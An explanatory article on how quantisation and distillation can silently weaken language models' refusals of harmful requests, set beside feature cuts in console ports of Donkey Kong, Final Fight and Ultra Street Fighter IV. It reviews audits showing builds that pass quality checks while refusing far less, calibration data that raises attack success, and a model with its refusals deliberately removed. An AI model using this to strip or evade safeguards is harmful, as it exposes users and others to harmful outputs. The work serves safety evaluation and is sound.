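# Loss of safety behaviour in quantised and distilled AI models, compared with feature cuts in console ports

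## What does it mean to port a language model?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers called weights. The developer tests the model on large servers, with the weights stored at full precision. Many people then run a smaller copy, often made by a third party, that fits on a laptop, a phone or a cheaper server. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) describes the usual copy on personal devices as about a quarter of the size of the model that the developer evaluated, and nearly as capable. The people who make these copies usually test only capability, and assume that the copy still declines the same harmful requests.

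A port is a version of a game or model that runs on a target other than the one its developers built it for. The original is the version they designed and evaluated first. Home versions of arcade games often lacked levels or characters, but players could list what was missing, something users of a ported model usually cannot do. A build is one specific ported file of a model, and one original can have many. For example, *quantize*, the guide to the conversion tool in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, lists 23 compressed versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from 1.87 to 7.95 gibibytes.

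Third parties supply a large share of these files. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed the download logs of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Three groups that repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models. Among the most downloaded models, compressed ones of the kind described below rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Researchers also use third-party files. Six of the seven sets of compressed files that *PRISM* (2026) lists for its experiments came from outside uploaders, and one came from the model's own developer.

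Two model files can carry the same label and hold different numbers, so a test of one is only indirect evidence about the other. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines 198 of the most-downloaded repositories in one popular format, from 61 publishers. It lists what determines a build: the original weights, the compression recipe, any sample data that guided the compression, parts such as the chat template (explained below), and the software and hardware used for the conversion. None of the 198 repositories fully recorded the software and hardware. Four disclosed everything else, but when Liu and Tsai tried to recreate their published 4-bit files from that information, they matched none of them. After adding a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part of the network, they matched seven of eight target files bit for bit.

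### Quantisation

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of values. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.33 becomes 0.30 and a weight of -0.06 becomes -0.10. The rounding errors (quantised weight minus original weight) are -0.03 and -0.04. With four bits, every weight in a group must take one of sixteen values.

The spacing between the points, called the step, depends on the weights themselves. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) defines the step as the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 2 to the power (bits - 1), and the quantised weight as the step times the rounded value of (weight / step). At four bits, a group whose largest weight by absolute value is -0.8 therefore gets a step of 0.8 / 8 = 0.1, as in the example. One unusually large weight widens the step for every weight in its group, so quantisers work on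 small groups and give each its own scale.

Those scales also take up storage, so they count towards bits per weight, the average storage used for each weight. In Kaya's 4-bit builds, each group of 64 weights needs 32 extra bits for its scale and offset, which brings the average to 4.5. Eight billion weights still shrink from 16 GB at 16 bits each (8 billion × 16 / 8 bytes) to 4.5 GB at 4.5 bits each. The sizes in llama.cpp's guide match this arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 16 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 4.9 GB in a popular format that averages 4.9 bits per weight.

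Quantisers differ in how they choose the rounded values:

- Round-to-nearest moves each weight to the closest allowed value and looks at nothing else.
- AWQ finds the weights that handle the strongest signals inside the network and scales them up before rounding, so that they lose less in proportion.
- GPTQ, which Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, introduced, rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the ones still to come so as to offset the error made so far.
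- GGUF is a file format rather than a rounding method: as Hugging Face's *GGUF* documentation explains, it keeps a model's weights and descriptive data in a single file, and it allows many kinds of quantised number.

AWQ and GPTQ both need calibration data, a sample of text that the quantiser runs through the original model to find which weights matter most. *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) expresses both methods in nearly the same form, as choosing quantised weights for each layer so that the layer's output on the calibration text changes as little as possible. GGUF builds can also use calibration, through an "importance matrix" that determines which rounding errors the quantiser weighs most heavily.

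The gain from calibration can be large at low bit widths. Lin and colleagues measured it using perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts a reference text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. For one model with 6.7 billion weights, 3-bit round-to-nearest raised perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54, while 3-bit AWQ raised it only to 11.39. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, found a more extreme case in a small coding model. Its builds at three low bit widths solved none of 164 programming tasks without calibration, but solved between 76 and 113 when the same weights and software were used with an importance matrix.

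Calibration preserves the behaviours that the sample text exercises. Patodiya calibrated some builds on Wikipedia articles and others on Python code, which is sensible for a coding model, but neither contains many refusals of harmful requests.

All of these methods work on a finished model. Developers can also quantise during training, which lets the weights adapt to the rounding, but Frantar and colleagues note that this usually requires extensive retraining, which is too costly for most people who port models. GPTQ, by contrast, quantised models of about 175 billion weights in roughly four hours on a single graphics processor.

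Besides its weights, a running model keeps a KV cache in memory. The cache holds intermediate values for the text the model has already processed, so that it need not compute them again for each new token. It grows with the length of the conversation, and the software that runs the model can quantise it too. Modular's *LLM quantization*, a page in the software company's handbook, gives the commercial reason: a smaller cache per token lets one machine serve more requests at once. An operator can change this setting without changing the model file, so two people with identical files may still run different ports.

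### Distillation and pruning

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. *KDFP* (2026) traces the idea to work by Bucilua and colleagues in 2006. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named it and gave it its standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They observed that the probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of being a carrot. A student trained on the full set of probabilities can learn these relations, which are missing from the correct label alone.

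A language model's output probabilities are for the next token. Suppose a teacher model receives a questionable request and assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "Sorry", 0.2 to "Sure" and 0.1 to "Well" as the first word of its reply. Training a student on these probabilities gives it all three numbers, while training it only on written answers typically gives it a reply that opens with "Sorry" and no information about how likely "Sure" was.

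A common training objective combines the two sources:

L = (1 - a) × cross-entropy + a × KL divergence

Cross-entropy penalises the student for giving a low probability to the token in the reference answer. KL divergence penalises it for spreading probability over the possible next tokens differently from the teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines KL divergence as the sum, over those tokens, of the teacher's probability multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two penalties. If the student in the example gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reference answer opens with "Sorry", the cross-entropy is 0.69 and the KL divergence is 0.09. With a = 0.5, the setting used in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in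 Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026), the loss is 0.39. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss across many thousands of tokens.

The second term requires the teacher's probabilities, but companies that sell access to a model often return only text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the formula then reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. *SODA* (2026) calls this the dominant approach when the teacher is a proprietary model.

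It is harder to say how much the choice matters for behaviour outside the training examples. Hinton and colleagues trained a student on its teacher's probabilities after removing every image of the digit 3 from the data, and the student still misread only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. So a student can learn something that its training examples did not directly include. However, recognising handwritten digits is very different from refusing requests, and the experiment did not test students trained only on text.

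Quantisation and distillation both produce a smaller model. Quantisation rounds the weights of an existing model, so each new weight can be compared directly with its original. Distillation trains a different model, which has its own weights and often its own earlier training. In the experiments of Budathoki and colleagues, a Llama model with 8 billion weights taught one with 3 billion that Meta had already trained to refuse. Such a student can be compared with its teacher or with its own earlier version, and it can match one while drifting from the other.

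Pruning is a third way to shrink a model. It removes some of the weights or whole layers, whereas quantisation keeps every weight but stores it less precisely.

### Safety behaviours and how to measure them

After its first round of training, on a large body of text, a language model continues whatever text it receives. Developers add refusal afterwards, usually in two stages described by Budathoki and colleagues. They first fine-tune the model on example conversations, some of which show a harmful request and a reply that declines it. They then use preference training, in which people or other models compare candidate replies and the training raises the probability of the preferred ones. Both stages adjust the same weights that hold the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry. Any method that changes the weights can therefore change refusal, which is not a separate part that a porter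 could keep or leave out.

Chat models also depend on a chat template, a set of control markers that show which text is the user's and which is the model's. The template usually comes with the model file, but whoever packages a port can change it or leave it out. The model may then receive requests in a different format from the one in which it learned to refuse.

Researchers mostly measure three rates. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts, often ones written to trick the model, that get a harmful answer. These two rates need not add up to 100%. If a model declines 90 of 100 harmful prompts, answers seven and produces gibberish for three, its refusal rate is 90% and its attack success rate is 7%. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model declines, such as a question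 about how to kill a frozen program. Researchers measure it on separate sets of safe prompts that sound dangerous. The first two rates mean little without it, because a port that refuses everything would score perfectly on both.

Researchers have to decide what counts as a refusal. Searching for phrases such as "I can't" is easy, but it wrongly counts replies that apologise and then comply. Most studies therefore use a judge, either a person or, more often, another language model, to read and label each reply. Kaya labelled several hundred replies by hand and compared the labels with those of a model judge. They matched on 78% to 90% of replies, depending on the model under test. For one model, the judge labelled 21% of replies harmful, while Kaya labelled 38% harmful. Much of that gap came from replies that hit a length limit just as they had begun to comply, which Kaya counted as harmful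 and the judge often did not. Rates from different judges are therefore a poor basis for comparison. Using the same judge for the original and the port is fairer, though the judge's errors can still make the change look smaller or larger than it is.

We can make that comparison with two figures. The shift is the change in a rate between the original and a build, on the same prompts, in percentage points. Churn is the share of prompts whose label changes in either direction. If six of 100 prompts go from refusal to compliance and four go the other way, the refusal rate shifts by -2 points while churn is 10%. A small shift can hide high churn, and a person who sends one of those six prompts gets compliance where the model the developer tested refused.

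### Silent losses

Some failures of a port are obvious. Patodiya ran 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, and found seven that solved at most six of 164 programming tasks. Anyone who asked one of these files for code would soon notice, yet five of the seven were still in the library, unchanged, about two months later. Neither the library's pages nor the file data that Patodiya examined recorded any test of whether the files worked.

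A loss is silent when neither the maker's usual checks nor ordinary use reveals it. According to llama.cpp's guide, the usual checks are perplexity and the KL divergence between the quantised model's predictions and the original's. Both are likelihood checks, which test how well a model predicts reference text, and both average over many tokens. If the text is ordinary prose, a change confined to the first few words of a reply to a harmful request may barely affect the average. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, notes that people often screen builds on quality first and test safety later, if at all. The paper defines the dangerous case as a build whose measured quality stays within two points of the original's, or improves, while its refusal rate falls by at least ten points. Kadadekar's data include such builds, though the thresholds are a matter of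 choice.

Ordinary use is no better at revealing changes in safety behaviour. People who ask for recipes and spreadsheet formulas never send the requests that would expose weaker refusals, and people who do send them have little reason to complain when the model answers. Over-refusal is easier to notice because it annoys people, but users who have never run the original model cannot tell whether the port caused it.

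A developer with limited time needs to know which losses they can predict before testing, from the model, the method and the number of bits, and which vary so much between builds that only testing each build will reveal them.

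## What did home versions of arcade games lose, and how did players know?

In the 1980s, arcade machines were far more powerful than home consoles. *Port or conversion* (Grabarczyk and Aarseth, 2019) puts the gap at five to ten years of hardware development. Programmers could not reproduce arcade games exactly on the consoles, and buyers did not expect them to. Magazines often printed detailed comparisons of the home versions, so players could learn what was missing before buying one.

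People used the word "port" for two ways of making a home version. Some programmers reused the original's code. Others never saw the code and rebuilt the game from its look and feel, sometimes with only a videotape of someone playing. Grabarczyk and Aarseth call a rebuilt game a conversion. Quantisation is closer to reusing the code, and distillation is closer to rebuilding the game.

### Donkey Kong

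Nintendo's *Donkey Kong* reached arcades in 1981. The player guides Mario up four single-screen stages: sloping girders, conveyor belts that carry trays of cement, elevators, and a steel frame whose rivets he must remove. Coleco, an American company that held the console licence, hired the programmer Garry Kitchen in the spring of 1982 to write a version for the Atari 2600. Kitchen's version has only two of the four stages.

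Kitchen blames the missing stages on a lack of time and memory. In Retro Video Gamer's *RVG Interviews*, he recalls working for three to four months towards a fixed date, with no sleep in the last 72 hours. Coleco also refused to pay for an 8 KB cartridge, though the technology was readily available, and limited him to 4 KB. He says he would have included all four stages with the larger cartridge and a longer schedule. In the Video Game History Foundation's later conversation with him, *Donkey Kong came to the Atari 2600 thanks to Garry Kitchen*, he adds that 8 KB alone would not have helped, because he had no time left to fill it. Coleco's owners expected to sell every cartridge they could manufacture, so they saw no reason to spend more on each one.

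A rumour held that Coleco had weakened the Atari version on purpose to make its own console, the ColecoVision, look better. Kitchen denies it. He is recalling events from decades earlier, but his two accounts agree, and the motive he gives Coleco is unflattering. The ColecoVision version also lacks a stage, the cement factory, though reviewers praised it for being close to the arcade game.

Even the stages that Kitchen kept had to change. The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, too little for a picture of the whole screen. The console holds the graphics for only one line, so the program has to keep changing them while the television draws the picture from top to bottom. Kitchen first drew the girders flat because the machine repeats or mirrors the left half of the background to fill the right half, which rules out a continuous slope. Then an executive from Activision, another game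 publisher, told him during a visit that the ramps would slope if he worked for Activision. Kitchen rewrote that part of the program in about a week.

The program has 76 processor cycles for each line. By his rough figures, each change to a line takes eight cycles. Mario needs two changes (shape and colour), a barrel one, a hammer two and a mirrored background three, for a total of 64 cycles. A background whose two halves differ needs six changes, which raises the total to 88. Kitchen left the far left and far right of the background permanently black, which saved two changes per line and cut the total to 72, but narrowed the playing area. For similar reasons, no line could show more than one barrel, and Donkey Kong had to be a single colour because the same lines also displayed the player's remaining lives.

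Nintendo's own port followed in 1983 on the Famicom, which its engineers had designed with *Donkey Kong* in mind. Nintendo later sold the console abroad as the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES). This port lacks the cement factory and most of the cutscenes, the short animations between stages. The usual explanation is that the cartridge, with 16 KB for the program and 8 KB for graphics, had no room for them.

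DRW, a member of a forum for hobbyist NES programmers, doubted this because that cartridge size was typical of the console's first games, and *Donkey Kong Jr.*, released at the same time, has all four of its stages. Other members examined the file and found that the graphics memory for backgrounds was full, about half of it with drawings of Donkey Kong, but the memory for moving objects had more than 30 unused slots. One member counted 16 new graphics blocks that the missing stage would need. The program memory also looked nearly full, and several members thought that development time mattered at least as much as space. They never settled whether a better-organised cartridge could have held the stage.

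Flicker was also a problem because the console can show only eight small moving images on one line, and the cement trays travel in rows along flat belts. The trays did flicker when Nintendo restored the stage in a 2010 version with twice the program memory. "Not enough memory" is a fair summary of why the stage was missing, but it leaves out decisions about money, time and appearance.

Players needed to know none of this to spot the loss. The arcade machine had four stages and the cartridge had three.

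### Final Fight

In Capcom's arcade game *Final Fight* (1989), one or two players walk through a city and fight its gangs. Capcom's Super NES version, released in Japan in December 1990, left out the two-player mode, the Industrial Area stage and Guy, one of the three playable characters. Anyone who knew the original would notice that Guy and the two-player mode were gone before the first fight began. The missing stage took longer to notice, because players had to reach the point where it should have been.

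The maximum number of enemies on screen also fell, from nine or ten in the arcade version to two or three in the Super NES version. To compensate, the designers made the player stop more often to clear the screen and placed the enemies very differently. Nine opponents who would have attacked together might now arrive in three groups of three, which calls for different tactics even though the streets and moves look familiar.

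For the English-language version, Capcom also replaced two female enemies, Poison and Roxy, with men named Billy and Sid. It removed references to alcohol, turned a splash of blood into a generic explosion and lightened the skin of some of the darker-skinned enemies. An enemy who shouts "Oh! My God" when the player wrecks his car shouts "Oh! My Car" instead. The Japanese version ran on the same hardware without these changes, so memory and processing power cannot explain them.

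Later versions gradually restored what was missing. *Final Fight Guy*, which Capcom released in Japan in 1992, brought Guy back but dropped Cody, another of the three characters, and added a new opening to explain his absence. It still had no two-player mode or Industrial Area. The 1993 Sega CD version has all three characters, the missing stage and the two-player mode, as well as voice acting and a time-attack mode that the arcade game lacked. Judged by a list of features, it is better than the original, but it still shows fewer enemies, and Cody and Guy's combination attacks are much slower. Players could discover the slower attacks only by using them, because comparing the two feature lists would not reveal the difference.

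The 2001 Game Boy Advance version also has the missing stage and all three characters, but its developers took the character and background art from the Super NES versions, and its enemy placement resembles *Final Fight Guy*'s. It therefore kept changes that Capcom had made for a 1990 console, which shows that a port based on an earlier port can inherit losses its own hardware doesn't require.

### Ultra Street Fighter IV

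The gap between arcade and home narrowed during the 1990s. Grabarczyk and Aarseth describe Sony's first PlayStation as a simplified equivalent of an arcade board by Namco, and such similarities let programmers make very faithful ports. *Ultra Street Fighter IV*, a fighting game by Capcom, came to the PlayStation 4 (PS4) in 2015. The PS4 was more powerful than the PlayStation 3, which already ran the game, so the porters had little reason to leave anything out.

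Sony, which published the port, announced in PlayStation Blog's *Ultra Street Fighter IV Hits PS4 May 26th* (2015) that the PS4 version would include all the characters, levels and extra content released so far. Some players had complained of input lag on the PlayStation 3, a short delay between pressing a button and seeing the result. Sony told them that it had "eliminated" the delay, and repeated this less than a week before release in PlayStation Blog's *Ultra Street Fighter IV Hits PS4 Tuesday, New Enhancements Detailed*. The game runs at 60 frames per second, so a delay of three frames is only a twentieth of a second, but skilled players time their moves that closely.

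Players found faults in the *Ultra Street Fighter IV* port on the day of release. Their posts, which Ashcraft (2015) collected for the gaming site Kotaku, described slow menus, missing or wrong sounds, visual glitches, and a teleport move that seemed slower and shorter than before. Within two days of release, Capcom had acknowledged the problems and kept the port out of its tournament series, the Capcom Pro Tour. *Capcom Acknowledges Severe Ultra Street Fighter IV Problems, Pulls Game From Tournament* (Futter, 2015) reproduced the statement that each region would keep its current hardware for the rest of the 2015 tour "until otherwise announced".

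Posts from annoyed players on release day are weak evidence about any single fault, since people can misjudge a fraction of a second. Sony's own patch notes are better evidence, and they confirm much of what the players reported. The company released three updates in North America with 39 listed changes between them:

- The update of 3 June reduced lag in the menus, dealt with projectiles that disappeared, restored several missing sounds and fixed the animation of the teleport. The notes do not mention the distance the move covers.
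- The update of 11 June "reduced input latency", about two weeks after Sony had sold the game on having no such delay.
- The update of 6 July repaired the graphics of the Sonic Boom, one of the best-known attacks in the series, nearly six weeks after release.

One of the reported faults was deliberate, though players could not tell this from the game itself. The opening screen displayed "Press Start", although the PS4 controller has no Start button. Sony explained that the developers had left the words in as a tribute to the game's arcade roots, and changed them because players asked.

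Sony's staff had played the port before release, and the first announcement included a joke that they were playing it too much to release it sooner. The public record does not show whether they did not find the faults, or found them and the release date stayed the same.

### Four kinds of loss

The three games lost things in four ways, which differ in who knew beforehand and in what it took to notice.

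The simplest kind of loss is content that developers choose to remove to save memory, time or money, such as the cement factory in *Donkey Kong* or Guy in *Final Fight*. The developers know about these cuts first, and a player who knows the original can notice them within a session or two. But people notice mainly what they look for. Reviewers of *Donkey Kong* ports often mentioned the missing stages, but few mentioned the missing table of high scores and players' initials, which mattered to anyone who competed for a place on it.

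Developers can also misjudge what players will miss. Tod Frye, who wrote the Atari 2600 version of *Pac-Man*, decided that the maze layout was not very important and designed his own, which proved very controversial. A 2015 version by an amateur programmer for the same console kept much more of the original's look, sound and rules, so hardware was not the main obstacle. Grabarczyk and Aarseth find that players generally forgave weaker graphics as unavoidable but objected to even small changes in how a game worked. The main complaint about the PlayStation version of *Marvel vs. Capcom*, for instance, was that players could no longer switch characters during a tag battle.

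Quantisation has no equivalent of this choice, since nobody decides which refusals to drop.

Other losses are knock-on changes, which follow from a limit elsewhere. Fewer enemies on screen led to new enemy placement in *Final Fight*, and sloping ramps led to a narrower playing area in *Donkey Kong*. Developers usually know about these changes because they require extra work, but they may not foresee every effect on play. The girders in the NES version of *Donkey Kong* slope less steeply than in the arcade because the television picture is less tall. The slopes determine the lengths of the ladders, and a longer ladder is a quicker route to the top but exposes Mario to barrels for longer, so a change that looks cosmetic alters the risks a player weighs. Practised players might notice the difference within a few games, while a newcomer would assume the game had always been that way.

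A publisher knows about every change made for content policy, such as the censorship of *Final Fight*, because someone has to redraw each character and rewrite each line. American players with only the American cartridge could see that it differed from the arcade machine, but they needed the Japanese cartridge to learn that the console's limits were not the cause. Better hardware does not undo these changes. The English-language Sega CD version had room for the missing stage and for voice acting, but Capcom's licensee kept many of the same alterations and redrew Poison and Roxy in less revealing clothes. Similarly, a packager of a language model could deliberately train refusals away or add new ones, and someone who compares only the compressed model with the original could easily mistake that for damage from compression.

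The faults in *Ultra Street Fighter IV* were unintended, unannounced changes in behaviour, and the list of contents was complete. Players still found them within hours, because many had practised the same moves on other machines and could compare the two versions. Without that comparison, such a change can seem normal. Newman (2019) examines *Sonic the Hedgehog*, which ran more slowly in Britain than in Japan, with slower music and distorted graphics, because the two countries had different television standards. A British child with one console and one cartridge had no faster version for comparison.

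Some unintended behaviour also stays hidden until a player reaches an unusual situation, much as a weakened refusal stays hidden until someone sends a harmful request. The arcade version of *Donkey Kong* sets each stage's time limit, in hundreds, by multiplying the level number by ten and adding 40. It stores the result in a single byte, which can hold at most 255. At level 22 the result is 260, which wraps round to 4, and Mario dies after a few seconds, before he can finish the stage. The NES version uses different code, but a different arithmetic error has the same effect at level 133. A player would have to complete 396 stages to find it by playing.

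## Do quantised models refuse less, and do quality checks notice?

Some quantised models refuse far less often than their originals, some refuse slightly more often, and many refuse about as often. Ordinary quality checks do not reliably distinguish these cases. The evidence comes from audits in which researchers send the same prompts to an original model and its quantised versions and compare the replies.

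Early audits already disagreed. One of the 2024 studies reviewed in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) found that quantised models resisted complex jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into complying) better than their originals. Most of the 2024 studies used models and methods that have since been replaced.

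### The safest method depends on the model

Kharinaev and colleagues used six quantisation methods to produce 66 model variants, which they compared on four benchmarks. Four of the methods work on a finished model and two quantise during training. No method was consistently the safest.

An earlier version of their study, with two models and four methods, shows how the ranking can reverse. The researchers asked each build 1,067 questions, chosen because a careful model would probably refuse them, and a judge model labelled the replies. The table gives the percentage labelled safe, which includes harmless answers as well as refusals.

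| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | 70.1 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | 77.9 |

QUIK, which leaves some of the most important weights unrounded, was the best 4-bit method for Llama and the worst for Mistral. On Llama, a 2-bit build made with AQLM gave more safe replies than a 4-bit build made with QuIP#, so using more bits did not always make a model safer.

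Five linguists also labelled replies from some of the Llama versions. They judged 7.4% of the original model's replies unsafe, compared with 7.8% for the 4-bit QUIK build and 13.5% for the 2-bit QuIP# build. The 2-bit build also produced gibberish or repeated itself in 6.3% of replies, compared with 0.7% for the original, so its users would have had some warning. The judge model's labels matched the linguists' 92% of the time, which makes the automatic figures in the table more credible.

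In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report much greater damage. They measured attack success rates for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, before trying to repair the damage. The original Llama gave harmful answers to 0.3% of the test prompts. Quantising it to four bits using harmless text raised the rate to between 16.9% and 42.3% across three different methods. Gemma's rate rose from 9.2% to between 20.7% and 39.4%.

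Rounding probably caused only part of this, because all three methods also fine-tune the model, and fine-tuning on new text can weaken refusal by itself. The 8-bit results support this. Each extra bit halves the step between allowed values, so rounding errors at eight bits are about a sixteenth of those at four. Yet with the same three methods, Llama's attack success rates at eight bits were 15.1% to 41.7%, almost as high as at four. Rounding and fine-tuning can also compound each other. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* finds that quantised models lose more of their safety training during fine-tuning than full-precision models do.

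AWQ involves no fine-tuning, so it should give a cleaner measure of rounding's effect. In Chen and colleagues' main result, a 4-bit AWQ build of Llama gave harmful answers to 42.4% of the prompts, but they had changed the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. With the same settings, the original gave harmful answers to 25.1%, so the rise is 17.3 points rather than 42.1. An 8-bit AWQ build reached 39.1%, which is hard to explain by rounding alone because other researchers found almost no change at eight bits.

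In a further comparison, Chen and colleagues varied only the number of bits. For Llama quantised with AWQ, the attack success rate was 10.5% at eight bits, 17.4% at four, 29.5% at three and 38.6% at two. The other methods also got worse with each step down. This pattern is more trustworthy than the individual numbers, because the paper gives different values for several of them in its text and tables.

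The text used to guide quantisation also affects safety. When it included harmful examples, all three fine-tuning methods produced attack success rates above 50% on both models. Anyone who quantises a model using a downloaded dataset they haven't read takes this risk, largely regardless of the method they choose.

### Builds that pass a quality check and refuse less

Chen and colleagues' results are mixed on whether a porter who tests only quality would notice a drop in refusal. On MT-Bench, where a judge model grades answers out of ten, the original Llama scored 6.65 and the three fine-tuned 4-bit builds scored between 6.40 and 6.71. A porter looking only at those grades would see little wrong. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, the builds scored about five to seven points lower than the original, which might have prompted a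 closer look.

Kadadekar designed an audit to answer this question, covering 51 combinations of model and format. The six models came from four families, and the largest had about seven billion weights. They were tested in up to seven levels of GGUF precision and in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ. Kadadekar gave each combination 735 prompts testing quality, including summaries, questions and programming tasks, and 468 testing safety. Where a model had no full-precision run, Kadadekar compared its builds with the least compressed one available, so the comparison would not show any damage already present at that level.

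The main quality measure was BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how close a reply is in meaning to a reference answer. Nine builds fitted the dangerous case defined earlier, with quality down by no more than two points and refusal down by at least ten. A tenth build, a 2-bit version of Mistral 7B, narrowly missed the quality limit, losing 2.12 points.

| Model | Build | Change in quality | Change in refusal |
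|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | -68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | -61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | -55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | -0.83 | -22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | -20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | -1.46 | -15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +0.98 | -13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | -0.26 | -12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.39 | -12.27 |
| Mistral 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | -2.12 | -11.36 |

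The AWQ build of Llama-3.2-1B gained 8.27 points on its quality score, but its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 61.82 points. Even if the original model refused every such request, this build refused only about 38% of them. A porter whose rule is to reject any build that loses more than two points of quality would accept it. If the porter then chose between the AWQ and GPTQ builds by quality score, they would pick GPTQ, which refused even less.

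The higher score means that the build's replies to ordinary prompts came closer to the reference answers. This can happen when replies change in length or style, so the score does not show that rounding improved the model. The Sega CD *Final Fight* is a mild parallel, since it had a longer feature list but slower attacks.

Quality checks would have caught some of the bad builds, such as both 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lost quality and safety together. But seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds were among the nine hidden cases, so in this audit a quality check would have missed most of the serious losses in those two formats.

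The GGUF builds preserved refusals much better at moderate compression. In names such as Q8_0 and Q4_K_M, the number gives the approximate bits per weight. Across the 22 builds from Q8_0 down to Q4_K_M, the refusal rate according to the judge changed by at most 2.73 points. The largest change was 8.18 points at three bits and 16.36 at two, compared with 56.82 for AWQ and 51.36 for GPTQ, both at four bits. A porter therefore can't predict from "four bits" alone whether the refusal rate will barely change or collapse.

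That comparison cannot separate the effect of format from the effect of software, because the GGUF builds ran in llama.cpp through Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds used separate programs. A difference in how the programs applied the chat template, for example, could by itself change how often a model refuses.

Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. The table of hidden cases uses a direct count instead of the judge's labels, and the two can differ greatly. For the Q4_K_M build of Mistral 7B, counting refusals by matching phrases gave a rate 65 points away from the judge's. By the judge's count, no 3-bit build changed by more than 8.18 points, so the 3-bit Llama in the table would have missed the ten-point threshold. The larger falls are more certain. No person checked the labels, but Kadadekar had a second model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies.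 It agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and Kadadekar reports that none of the ten builds changed category after the relabelling.

A test of whether a model can recognise safe answers can miss a loss of refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues included a copy of Llama 3.1 8B from which someone had deliberately removed the tendency to refuse. It scored 73.9 on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of what is safe or ethical, exactly the same as the original. But when it had to write its own replies to the 1,067 questions, only 63.3% were safe, against 93.1% for the original.

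### Why a pooled correlation misleads

A good quality score may not make good refusal more likely in a given model, even if quality and refusal tend to rise and fall together across many builds. A correlation across different models can point the opposite way from the correlation among builds of each model, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

Suppose model A has three builds with quality scores of 60, 62 and 64 and refusal rates of 50%, 45% and 40%. Model B has three builds with scores of 80, 82 and 84 and refusal rates of 90%, 85% and 80%. Within each model, the refusal rate falls as quality rises, with a correlation of -1. Across all six builds, the correlation is +0.93, because model B scores higher than model A on both measures.

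The pooled figure shows whether better models also refuse more. But a porter has already chosen a model and wants to know which of its builds has kept the model's refusals. In this example, a porter who relied on the pooled figure would pick the worst build of whichever model they had chosen.

Kadadekar calculated the correlations between 36 pairs of quality and safety measures within each of the six models. Every pair had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. The correlation between BERTScore and refusal was positive in three models and negative in three.

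This result is weaker than it may sound because each correlation rests on only a handful of builds, so chance can easily decide its sign. If quality and refusal were unrelated and each sign were equally likely, six models would still give a mixture of signs about 97% of the time. The 36 splits are therefore good evidence that no dependable relationship holds across models, but poor evidence that higher quality goes with lower refusal in any particular model. Kadadekar accepts that the individual correlations have little statistical power and treats the hidden cases as the decisive evidence. A single build that gains quality but loses most of its refusals is enough to show that measuring quality cannot replace measuring refusal.

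### Refusal can shift in either direction

Kaya found that rounding can add refusals as well as remove them, whereas a smaller cartridge could never have added stages to *Donkey Kong*.

Kaya tested three chat models with three or four billion weights each: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B, and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Kaya pre-registered the study by writing down the main tests and the rules for interpreting them before collecting the data, though in a private record rather than a public registry.

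An 8-bit build of each model served as a control. It predicted ordinary text almost identically to the original but usually worded its replies differently, and the judge's label changed for 3% to 10% of prompts. These changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, leaving shifts of +0.7, -1.2 and -1.2 points that Kaya could not distinguish from zero. Even a nearly perfect copy answers some prompts that the original refuses, so a few such cases don't prove that a build is damaged. Kaya therefore looked for a change in the overall refusal rate.

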